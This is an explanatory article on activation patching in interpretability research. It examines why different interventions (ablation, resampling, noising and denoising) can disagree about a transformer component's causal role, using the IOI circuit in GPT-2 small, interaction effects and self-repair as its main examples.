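# Cross-mechanism activation patching: does a causal finding survive a change of intervention?

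## What is activation patching, and what does it mean to change the intervention?

Activation patching is a method for studying how a neural network produces its output. The experimenter runs the network on an input, overwrites one of its intermediate values and measures how much the output changes. If overwriting the output of one small part changes the network's answer, that part had some causal role in producing the answer. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour from its internal computation. Researchers began applying it to language models around 2020, and it is now one of the field's standard tools.

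A patching result depends on how the experimenter intervenes. The experimenter can replace an activation with zero, an average, or the value the network computed on another input. They can also add something to the activation instead of overwriting it, or alter the network's weights. A cross-mechanism test repeats the experiment on the same part of the network with a different intervention and checks whether the causal claim still holds. A claim such as "this part of the network moves the name to the output" is about the network, so it should not depend on which reasonable intervention the experimenter chose, though it sometimes does.

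### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for each token it can read from. How well the query matches each key determines that token's weight, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by one more matrix. An MLP transforms the information at each position separately.

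Heads and MLPs communicate through the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as the layer receives it and $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the summed output of the layer's heads. After the last layer the network converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token.

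After training, a network's weights stay the same for every input, while its activations, the numbers each part of the network computes, depend on the input. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can swap the vector that one head adds without changing any other term in that layer. Later layers compute with the altered sum, so an ordinary patch measures a component's effect along every route to the output, including routes through other components.

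### One experiment in three runs

The field's standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network should continue with "Mary". One simple way to get this right is to list the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which parts of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, carry out something like this procedure.

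An experiment on this task takes three runs of the network.

1. **Clean run.** The network processes the sentence above, and the experimenter saves its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The experimenter changes one word, so that the sentence reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John".
3. **Patched run.** The network processes the corrupted sentence again, but the experimenter overwrites the output of one component, say a single attention head, with the value saved from the clean run. Everything downstream proceeds as normal.

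If the patched run moves back towards "Mary", the head's clean output held information that distinguishes the two sentences, and the rest of the network used it.

To say how far the output moved, researchers usually take the logit difference between the two names:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$$

A positive value means that the network gives "Mary" a higher probability than the other name. Over 100,000 generated sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a value of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name was the more probable of the two in 99.3% of cases. Four years later, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reported an accuracy of only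 79.7% for the same task and model. The gap probably comes from the scoring. The 99.3% figure comes from comparing only the two names, whereas an accuracy score presumably requires the correct name to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary.

The recovered fraction puts the patched result on a common scale:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

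*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses this normalisation, in which 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. In an invented example, the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, and patching one head raises the corrupted run's logit difference to −1.4. The patch has closed 2.1 of a gap of 7, so $R = 0.3$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, since a patch may overshoot the clean behaviour or move the output further from it. The fraction also becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted outputs are close together.

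In this example, a patch could score 0.5 without supplying any information about Mary. It would only have to destroy the network's ability to tell the two names apart, which would bring the logit difference to about zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn of this false positive in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and advise checking each answer's logit separately.

The experimenter repeats the patched run for every component of interest and averages the results over many prompts. Zhang and Nanda patched each of GPT-2 small's heads over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected when its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. Such a sweep only finds components that respond to the difference between the two sentences. Components that detect that the text is English, or that a name is due next, behave the same way in both runs, so the sweep misses them. This selectivity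 is an advantage over cruder methods because it isolates one piece of information from everything else the network is processing.

A component may carry the relevant information even if patching it leaves the output unchanged, because another component may carry the same information in parallel. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for explaining interpretability to non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information is elsewhere in the network, which is too strong a conclusion.

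The experiment can also run the other way. Patching clean values into a corrupted run is denoising. Patching corrupted values into a clean run is noising, and the matching fraction is the drop from the clean result divided by the same gap:

$$R_{\text{noising}} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If noising the same invented head lowers the clean logit difference from 3.5 to 2.1, the fraction is 0.2, compared with 0.3 for denoising, and both numbers are correct. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, denoising tests whether a component's clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. They stress that the two tests are not symmetric and that neither result implies the other.

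### What changes when the intervention changes

Experiments like this one can lead to claims about particular heads. For example, Wang and colleagues identified three heads that copy the indirect object's name to the output, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, counting from zero). They called these Name Mover Heads and found that they place an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. They found the heads using path patching, a finer version of activation patching in which the replaced value reaches only chosen later components.

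A cross-mechanism test of the claim about head 9.9 would change only how the experimenter intervenes on the head, while keeping the same head, claim, network, prompts and output measure. This would also change the estimand, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines as the precise quantity a method targets. Denoising head 9.9 estimates how much of the gap its clean output restores when everything around it is corrupted. Setting the head to zero estimates how much worse the clean answer gets when the head contributes nothing. The two quantities can differ in size or even in sign, though both bear on the same claim.

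The table lists the main choices.

| What changes | Variant | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | Zero | Sets the activation to a vector of zeros |
| | Mean | Sets the activation to its average over a reference set of inputs |
| | Resampled | Sets the activation to its value on another input |
| | Optimised | Sets the activation to a constant found by optimisation, typically the one that harms performance least |
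| | Gaussian noise on the input | Adds random noise to the vectors of key input tokens to create the corrupted run |
| Direction | Denoising | Puts clean values into a corrupted run |
| | Noising | Puts corrupted values into a clean run |
| Operation | Replace | Overwrites the whole activation |
| | Erase a direction | Subtracts the part of activation $h$ that lies along a unit vector $u$, giving $h - (h \cdot u)\,u$ |
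| | Add a vector (steering) | Adds a chosen vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$, giving $h + \alpha v$ |
| Object altered | Activation | Changes a value during a single run |
| | Key-value cache | Changes the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, which later tokens read |
| | Weights | Changes the learned parameters, and so every run that uses them |

The rows overlap. Noising a component with values from a corrupted prompt, for instance, is resample ablation under another name.

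Ablation is the general term for removing a component's information, and the choice of value decides how much information goes. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, makes this precise by splitting a head's output into a part that is constant across a reference set of inputs and a part that varies with the input $x$:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$, while mean ablation keeps $\mu$ and removes only $\delta(x)$. The constant part, $\mu$, can matter a good deal because later layers may depend on it. Wang and colleagues suspected this dependence when zero ablation gave noisy results on GPT-2 small, and they used mean ablation instead.

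Mean ablation also requires choosing which inputs to average over. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar as IOI sentences but with three unrelated names. This removes the information that a name is repeated, which is required to solve the task, and keeps the information that a name belongs in a given position. Averaging over IOI sentences would have preserved the information about repetition, because every IOI sentence repeats a name. Two experimenters who both report "mean ablation" may therefore have removed quite different information.

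Mean ablation is not always the better choice. In a pilot on a small reasoning model, *Thinking Sparks!* found that the practical versions of mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study used zero ablation instead, and treated large effects only as evidence that the network depends on the heads when they are removed completely.

Unlike zero and mean ablation, resampling introduces a rival answer. If head 9.9 receives its value from the corrupted sentence, it stops promoting "Mary" and starts promoting "John", and both changes lower the logit difference. Gaussian noise is harder to class as a replacement value, because it alters the run that receives the patch rather than the value patched in. Zhang and Nanda point out that a noised sentence has no rival answer, so to compute a logit difference they had to use the one from the version of the experiment in which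 they swapped words.

The other operations change part of an activation or add to it. Erasing a direction removes the activation's component along one line and leaves everything at right angles to it untouched, so it suits a claim that the network encodes a concept along that line. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that ablations of any kind can establish whether a network uses a concept, but not how. Steering pushes the activation along a direction and tests whether the output changes accordingly, but it does not show whether the network ordinarily relies on that direction.

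How far an intervention reaches depends on what it changes. A patched activation lasts for one run. During text generation, the key-value cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model need not recompute them. Editing the cache changes the information available to later tokens without rerunning the earlier ones. A weight edit persists across inputs. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares a general model with a specialised one to find the weights that give rise to a behaviour. It also patches activations from the specialised model into the general one while both process the same input, but uses these patches only as supporting evidence, to find where a control signal flows once the network has written it. This setup differs considerably from the three-run experiment because its two runs use different models on the same prompt.

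Few studies vary all of these things at once, but some vary several. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares high-count and low-count prompts. It tests selected attention heads both by setting their output to zero and by replacing it with a mean from the opposite kind of prompt. It also patches in both directions and reports each separately, because averaging the two can hide a weak effect in one direction.

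### Changes that test something else

A patching result can also fail to hold when the experimenter changes the metric, the prompts or the model. These changes are worth checking, but they test other kinds of robustness.

The metric, which is applied after the intervention, determines how large the effect appears. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 to the logit of the right answer. This may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. A researcher who switches from logits to probabilities may therefore find that a component seems more or less important, even though nothing inside the network has changed.

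Changing the prompts can change which claim the experiment tests. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, observes that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task". It uses one corruption that changes which answer symbol is correct and another that changes which content is correct, and the two trace different information through the network. Similarly, in IOI, replacing the names with new ones finds where the network represents the names, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, while breaking the repetition finds what depends on a name occurring twice. If a head matters under one corruption but not the other, both results may be correct, but about different claims.

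The boundary is not always clear. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution as choices researchers often leave implicit. The reference distribution is a set of inputs, but in mean ablation it determines the value the experimenter writes into the network, so it belongs with the intervention. The choice between Gaussian noise and a swapped word is harder to classify because it changes both the input and the internal state of the corrupted run.

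Repeating an experiment on another model, or on the same architecture trained from a different random seed, tests whether a finding generalises. In their scheme for evaluating interpretability claims, Barez and colleagues distinguish stability, which is agreement across seeds, settings and paraphrased inputs, from causal validity, which is whether a component is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour and specific to it. A cross-mechanism test mainly tests causal validity.

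### A note on names

"Cross-mechanism activation patching" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term. Related work refers to robustness to the ablation method, triangulation, or convergent validity, a term from psychology for agreement between different measures of the same thing. Other work describes the idea without naming it. *From Approximation to Emergence*, for example, considers evidence for a circuit (the set of connected components that produces a behaviour) strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

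Cross-mechanism activation patching varies the intervention mechanism, the operation by which the experimenter changes the network. The term can be confusing because "mechanism" can also refer to the network's own workings. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, takes a mechanism to be the chain of causes that leads from an input to a behaviour, so a "cross-mechanism" test in that sense would compare two such chains inside the network. "Mechanistic" is ambiguous too, and Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses of it in interpretability research, some technical and some cultural. "Circuit" or "computation" is a safer word for the network's own workings.

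"Activation patching" has a narrower and a broader use. According to Geiger and colleagues, some authors mean only the transfer of a value from one run to another, others include ablations, and a few include arbitrary transformations closer to steering. Geiger and colleagues would keep the term for transfers between runs, which they call interchange interventions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, likewise separates patching, where the new value comes from a different input, from ablation, where it is zero or a mean. Barez and colleagues define patching broadly enough to cover any reference value. The narrow sense is more useful for comparing interventions, because readers can't tell which interventions a finding has survived if all of them are called "patching".

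## Why can two sound interventions disagree about the same component?

Two correctly performed interventions on the same component can give different answers because they estimate different quantities. Some disagreements are artefacts of an intervention pushing the network into a state it would not reach on ordinary inputs. Many others occur without this fault, and the simplest follows from addition alone.

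### Contrast and level

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, a single-author preprint, worked out what patching and ablation measure in an idealised network. The components of this network add their contributions to a single score, and the sign of the score decides between two answers. If $c_i(x)$ is the contribution of component $i$ on input $x$, and $c_0(x)$ is the contribution of everything else, the score is

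$$s(x) = c_0(x) + \sum_i c_i(x)$$

Suppose that the network correctly gives a positive score on input A and a negative score on input B. Patching component $i$ from A into B changes the score by the component's contrast between the two inputs. Ablating it on B changes the score by the component's level on B, with the sign reversed:

$$\Delta_{\text{patch}} = c_i(A) - c_i(B), \qquad \Delta_{\text{ablate}} = -c_i(B)$$

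Khemais ablates a component by editing its weights, but within this model setting its activation to zero does the same thing.

Neither quantity limits the other. A component that contributes 5 on both inputs has a contrast of zero, so patching it does nothing, but ablating it removes 5 from the score. If a component contributes 5 on A and nothing on B, patching its activation from A into B adds 5, while ablating it on B changes nothing.

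The difference can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a network has only two components, and each contributes 2 on input A and −1 on input B. Each component's mean contribution over the two inputs is 0.5. The table shows the results of intervening on the first component.

| Experiment | Component 1 | Component 2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A, untouched | 2 | 2 | 4 | A |
| Input B, untouched | −1 | −1 | −2 | B |
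| Patch from A into B | 2 | −1 | 1 | **A** (flipped) |
| Patch from B into A | −1 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Zero ablation on A | 0 | 2 | 2 | A |
| Zero ablation on B | 0 | −1 | −1 | B |
| Mean ablation on A | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | A |
| Mean ablation on B | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | B |

Only the patch from A into B changes the answer. A researcher who ran only that experiment would correctly conclude that one component's value from A is enough by itself to produce the answer A. A researcher who ran only ablations would also be right to conclude that the network does not need either component in particular to answer as it normally does. Khemais proves that such cases exist for any number of components greater than one.

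Both patches move the score by 3, the difference between the component's values on the two inputs, so each recovers a fraction of 0.5. They affect the answer differently only because input B's score starts at −2, closer to zero than input A's score of 4. Zero ablation moves the score by the size of the component's value, which is 2 on A and 1 on B. Mean ablation moves it by 1.5 on either input, half the difference, because the mean lies midway between the component's two values.

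Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer trained on a synthetic look-up task. Each prompt lists key-value pairs, then asks for one of the values. In one format the question shows the key itself, and in the other a substitute symbol that the network must first translate into the key. Patching the first layer's MLP output from one format into the other gave a median recovered fraction of 1.043 over 20 prompt pairs and flipped the network's answer in 85% of cases. Editing the weights that feed the same MLP output still left 57% of answers correct. The MLP's output was therefore sufficient to switch the behaviour but far from necessary for a correct answer.

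Part of this gap may also arise because Khemais's weight edits remove only the few directions along which a component's activations differ most between formats, which may leave some relevant information in place. Khemais also treats a recovered fraction above 1 as a sign of redundancy, but the additive model does not support this. In that model, the fraction is the component's share of the total contrast, so two identical components score 0.5 each. A component can score above 1 only if the rest of the network contributes in the opposite direction.

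Larger, pretrained models show the same kind of disagreement. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) intervened on each attention layer and each MLP in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They replaced the component's output at the last token with either its value on another prompt or zeros, and measured the average squared change in the model's preference for the correct answer. On factual recall in GPT-2 small, the first MLP ranked only 9th of 24 components by the effect of zeroing, but first by the difference between the two interventions, because swapping its output had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing it. In one case, the model was completing "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". When the first MLP's output was replaced with its value from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from the most likely token to the 95th.

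Replacing this MLP's activation with one from another prompt did more damage than removing its information, and the amount of damage depended on the other prompt. The measured effect of the swap was 0.214 when the two prompts differed in both their subject and the relation they asked about, 0.172 when they shared a subject, and 0.081 when they shared a relation. This suggests that the MLP mainly carries information about the kind of fact the prompt asks for.

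### Denoising, noising and the interaction effect

In an additive network, denoising and noising move the score by the same amount. Transformers aren't additive, because each layer nonlinearly transforms the sum it receives, so a component's effect depends on the rest of the network's activations. Denoising measures that effect while the rest of the network processes the corrupted input, and noising measures it while the rest processes the clean input, so the two can give different results.

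Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, described this difference using causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework that divides a cause's total effect among the routes it takes. Let $Y(r, m)$ be the output when the rest of the network starts from run $r$ and the component takes its value from run $m$, where 1 stands for the clean run and 0 for the corrupted run. Denoising estimates the pure indirect effect (PIE):

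$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$$

Noising estimates the natural indirect effect (NIE):

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$$

The difference between them is the interaction effect (INT):

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) - Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)$$

For the invented head in the three-run experiment, denoising moves the logit difference by 2.1 and noising moves it by 1.4. The interaction effect is therefore −0.7, which means the head matters less when the rest of the network already has the clean information.

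These labels vary between authors. Judea Pearl's original 2001 definition of the natural indirect effect corresponds to what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect. In another paper, "natural indirect effect" may therefore refer to either noising or denoising.

Logic gates show how far apart the two estimates can be. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine two components, A and B, that feed a third. Suppose A and B both equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the experimenter patches A. The last row of the table adds a case where the output is the average of A and B.

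| Output | Corrupted run | A denoised | A noised | Clean run | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the AND gate, restoring A doesn't repair the output because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A breaks it. In the OR gate, restoring A is enough to repair the output, while corrupting A has no effect because B is still clean. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, AND gates resemble a chain in which a later attention head depends on an earlier one, and OR gates resemble heads that do the same job in parallel. A researcher who uses only denoising will miss A and B in the AND gate, and one who uses only noising will miss them in the OR gate.

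The network with two identical components acts as an OR gate when the experimenter records only its answer, because the answer is A whenever at least one component has its value from input A. When the experimenter records the score instead, the interaction effect is zero. The interaction effect therefore depends on the output measure as well as the network.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derived what controls its size. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two inputs. Let $\delta_B$ be the change in everything that reaches the same point in the residual stream by going around the component. If the output measure is a smooth function $\Psi$ of the residual stream at that point, then

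$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_z \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

Here $\nabla^2 \Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, which describes how sharply $\Psi$ curves, and $\bar{H}$ is the average of this matrix over the region between the four runs. The maximum is taken over the same region. The interaction is small if the two prompts produce similar activations, or if the later layers respond almost linearly to the change.

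Experiments on five tasks fit this account. For each task, the researchers ranked all the attention heads by denoising and by noising, then computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when the two orders are identical. The correlation reached 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On IOI it was 0.919 when the corruption exchanged the two names, but only 0.509 when the corrupted sentence contained three unrelated names. In larger models the rankings were sometimes almost unrelated. The correlation was 0.15 on IOI in GPT-2 medium, and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than, a task in which the model must complete a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

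Some artificial test models would not show this disagreement. Tracr compiles a program directly into transformer weights, so researchers know exactly what each resulting model computes and use these models as benchmarks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these programs and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them. Each compiled variable occupies its own part of the residual stream, so most effects add. A patching method that gives consistent results on such models may not do so on a trained one.

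The consequences are clearest in the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had already worked out roles for 26 heads. They identified three Name Mover Heads and eight Backup Name Mover Heads. The backups' importance showed up after the researchers disabled the Name Mover Heads, and they judged that four of the backups behave like Name Mover Heads. The circuit also includes heads that detect the repeated name, such as Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads. The table shows six of the 26 heads, with effects measured in logit difference and ranks out of all 144 heads in the model. The corrupted sentences contained three unrelated names.

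| Head | Role | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | +0.481 (4) | +0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | +0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
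| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | +0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | +0.544 |

Head 9.6 has the second-largest denoising effect in the model, but corrupting it in a clean run (noising) slightly improves the answer. A study that used only noising would classify this Name Mover Head as harmful. The four backup heads that resemble Name Mover Heads rank between 4 and 12 under denoising, but between 15 and 128 under noising.

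Denoising almost entirely misses the heads that detect repetition, so switching to it would not solve the problem. Noising ranks all nine of these heads in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them, head 5.5, that high. These heads' signal has little effect unless other heads are also processing a sentence with a repeated name, so they behave like inputs to an AND gate.

Whether a group of heads helps or hurts can depend on the state of the other heads, so sound experiments need not agree on the sign of its contribution. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the 26 heads of the IOI circuit together, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they noised all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact, and noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is corrupted, the same heads push towards the wrong name, and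 noising them raises the logit difference by 1.08.

### Self-repair

Zeroing one of the two identical components left the other at its old value. But in a transformer, later components may change their output after an ablation and compensate for part of the damage, so the ablation measures only the damage that remains.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) brought this behaviour to wide attention. It compared two measures of each layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how far that logit changes when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets the rest of the network respond. For most layers and prompts, ablation reduced the logit by less than the direct effect.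 It should have reduced it by at least as much, since ablation also deprives later layers of input from the ablated layer.

Two responses explained the shortfall. After the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLPs, which normally push down the logit of the top answer, pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

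In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied self-repair after ablating single attention heads rather than whole layers, using the models' general training text instead of factual prompts. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has restored about 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the repair exceeded the loss, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

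Possibly 30% of the repair came from the final normalization, without any response from other heads or MLPs. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by its overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies all the other contributions, by an amount that depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens for which one head in Pythia-160M mattered most. Resample ablation caused this amplification on 91% of those tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on all of them. The three methods can therefore disagree partly because they cause different amounts of repair.

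A small ablation effect can come from self-repair or, as Khemais points out, from redundant components that never respond to each other. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can ablate a component while holding later components at their pre-ablation values. If this does more damage than ablation alone, the later components were compensating for the loss.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on IOI in GPT-2 small. Ablating all three Name Mover Heads reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Ablating the Name Mover Heads and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

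They also proved that some backups are impossible to detect in the intact network. A perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so no score built from those three measurements can separate them. They instead remove the known heads first, then rank the remaining heads by how much each one's ablation effect has grown. They scored each ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Ordinary single ablation scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and the new method scored 0.94. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage scored only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads the experimenter removes.

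Khemais cites Gong and colleagues' work as measuring how ablation understates importance in nine models. The evidence is much stronger for GPT-2 small than for the other eight, which have no documented backup heads to check against. In those eight, Gong and colleagues tested whether their method chose useful additions to a circuit that copies repeated text. The heads it chose beat random heads in all eight models, but beat each model's next-strongest heads of the same type in only five.

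Even the list of heads that act as backups depends on the experiment. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how each head's noising effect changed after they noised the three Name Mover Heads. For three of the four backup heads that resemble Name Mover Heads, the effect barely changed. Head 10.2 has only a small interaction effect, but its noising effect grew from +0.05 to +0.31. A negative interaction effect is therefore not a reliable sign that a head will take over when another fails. These results do not directly contradict those of Gong and colleagues, who zeroed heads instead and reported the combined direct contribution of all eight backup heads.

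Self-repair also changes with the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, zeroed the heads that retrieve the correct name on IOI prompts in six Pythia models, which have between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They split the outcome exactly:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution that the ablation removed, and $H$ is the drop measured at the output. The other three terms are sources of repair. $R$ comes from heads that normally suppress the predicted name and suppress it less after the ablation, $B$ is the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final rescaling.

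When the removed contribution was 0.5 logits, the smallest model restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. In the largest model, about 0.38 logits remained lost. One reason is that the smallest model has more suppression that can be reduced to make up for the loss. Its suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest model. The same ablation effect can therefore correspond to removed contributions of very different sizes in a small model and a large one.

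The largest model still contains active backup heads. After comparable damage, the other heads' changes added up to only 0.07 logits of repair, but holding selected backup heads at their original outputs increased the harm by about 0.30 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that responses spread over many heads may partly cancel out, though they did not test this. Interaction effects also come from components that depend on each other in sequence, so weaker repair does not mean that interventions agree better in larger models. The rank correlations between denoising and noising are low in GPT-2 medium and XL.

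### How well the additive model predicts real ablations

The additive model assumes that deleting one component's contribution leaves the others unchanged. This is false even within a single transformer layer, because the MLP takes the attention heads' output as input. Khemais tested how much the error matters in five small transformers trained on the look-up task, each with four layers of four heads.

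For each network, Khemais chose sets of components to ablate and compared the additive model's prediction with the network's behaviour after the weight edit. The additive model kept any surviving part of a component's output at its original value, whereas the edited network recomputed everything. Khemais measured interaction as the largest gap between the two scores, then checked how often the prediction matched the edited network's answer.

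The model tended to predict the answer less often as the interaction grew. The rank correlation was −0.83 over all 39 sets and −0.85 over the 25 that Khemais added after the first 14. In those first 14, the model predicted well whenever the interaction was below about 6.8 logits and poorly whenever it was above about 10, with no cases in between. Khemais then applied this rule, unchanged, to every possible set in the five networks. It failed for nine of the 39 sets, six of them new, and seven sets fell between the two cutoffs, so Khemais withdrew it.

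A second task gave a similar correlation of −0.90, but it involved one trained network and 15 sets. Khemais also had to relax the criterion for choosing components, because the original left only three sets to test. The size of the interaction is useful for ranking ablations by how far to trust the additive model, but these experiments don't establish a cut-off for other networks.

Widening an ablation can reverse its effect. In one of the five networks, removing a single head's contribution made the network treat ordinary keys as substitutes on 93% of the relevant prompts. When the MLP in the same layer was also removed, the network handled ordinary keys correctly again but treated substitutes as ordinary keys on 98% of the relevant prompts.

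### When should two interventions agree?

Khemais proves that an activation patch and a weight edit give identical results if both remove the same directions from the output of the same single component, and the network then recomputes everything downstream. The patch must also cover every token position where the edited weights act. The component's activation does not depend on the weights that carry it into the residual stream, so both methods add the same vector to the stream. In the five networks, the largest difference was less than 0.00001 logits, which is rounding error. When Khemais estimated the patch's directions from separate data, the difference rose to as much as 6.6 logits.

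Patching and ablation give the same result only under narrow conditions. In an additive network, zero ablation matches a patch only if the component contributes nothing on the input that supplies the patch. Mean ablation matches it only if the component's mean equals its value on that input. Otherwise the two effects should differ in size, and one may flip the answer while the other does not, even when both move the score in the same direction. In a network whose later components can compensate for an ablation, the ablation's effect matches the component's direct effect only if those later components do not respond, or if the experimenter holds them and the final rescaling fixed.

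Denoising and noising agree when the interaction effect is zero. This happens if the change of input does not affect the component, if it does not affect anything that bypasses the component, or if these two changes have additive effects on the output. Researchers can approximate these conditions by choosing clean and corrupted prompts that differ very little, but this can leave part of the model's behavior untested. On IOI, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that exchanging the two names brings the denoising and noising rankings close together. It also removes all four Induction Heads from the top 26 under noising, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted sentence has three unrelated names. Both sentences in the exchanged pair repeat a name, so the patch no longer tests whether the model detects repetition.

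## How can an intervention produce an effect the untouched network does not have?

A patch mixes activations from two runs. The network may never reach the resulting state on its own, so its behaviour there may not reflect how it ordinarily works. The patch may activate a unit that is inactive on every real input, or change the answer through an activation direction that normally has no effect on it. It may also change the answer because the network is easily disrupted at that point. A second intervention can expose such an artefact only if it does not produce the same one.

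### States the network never reaches

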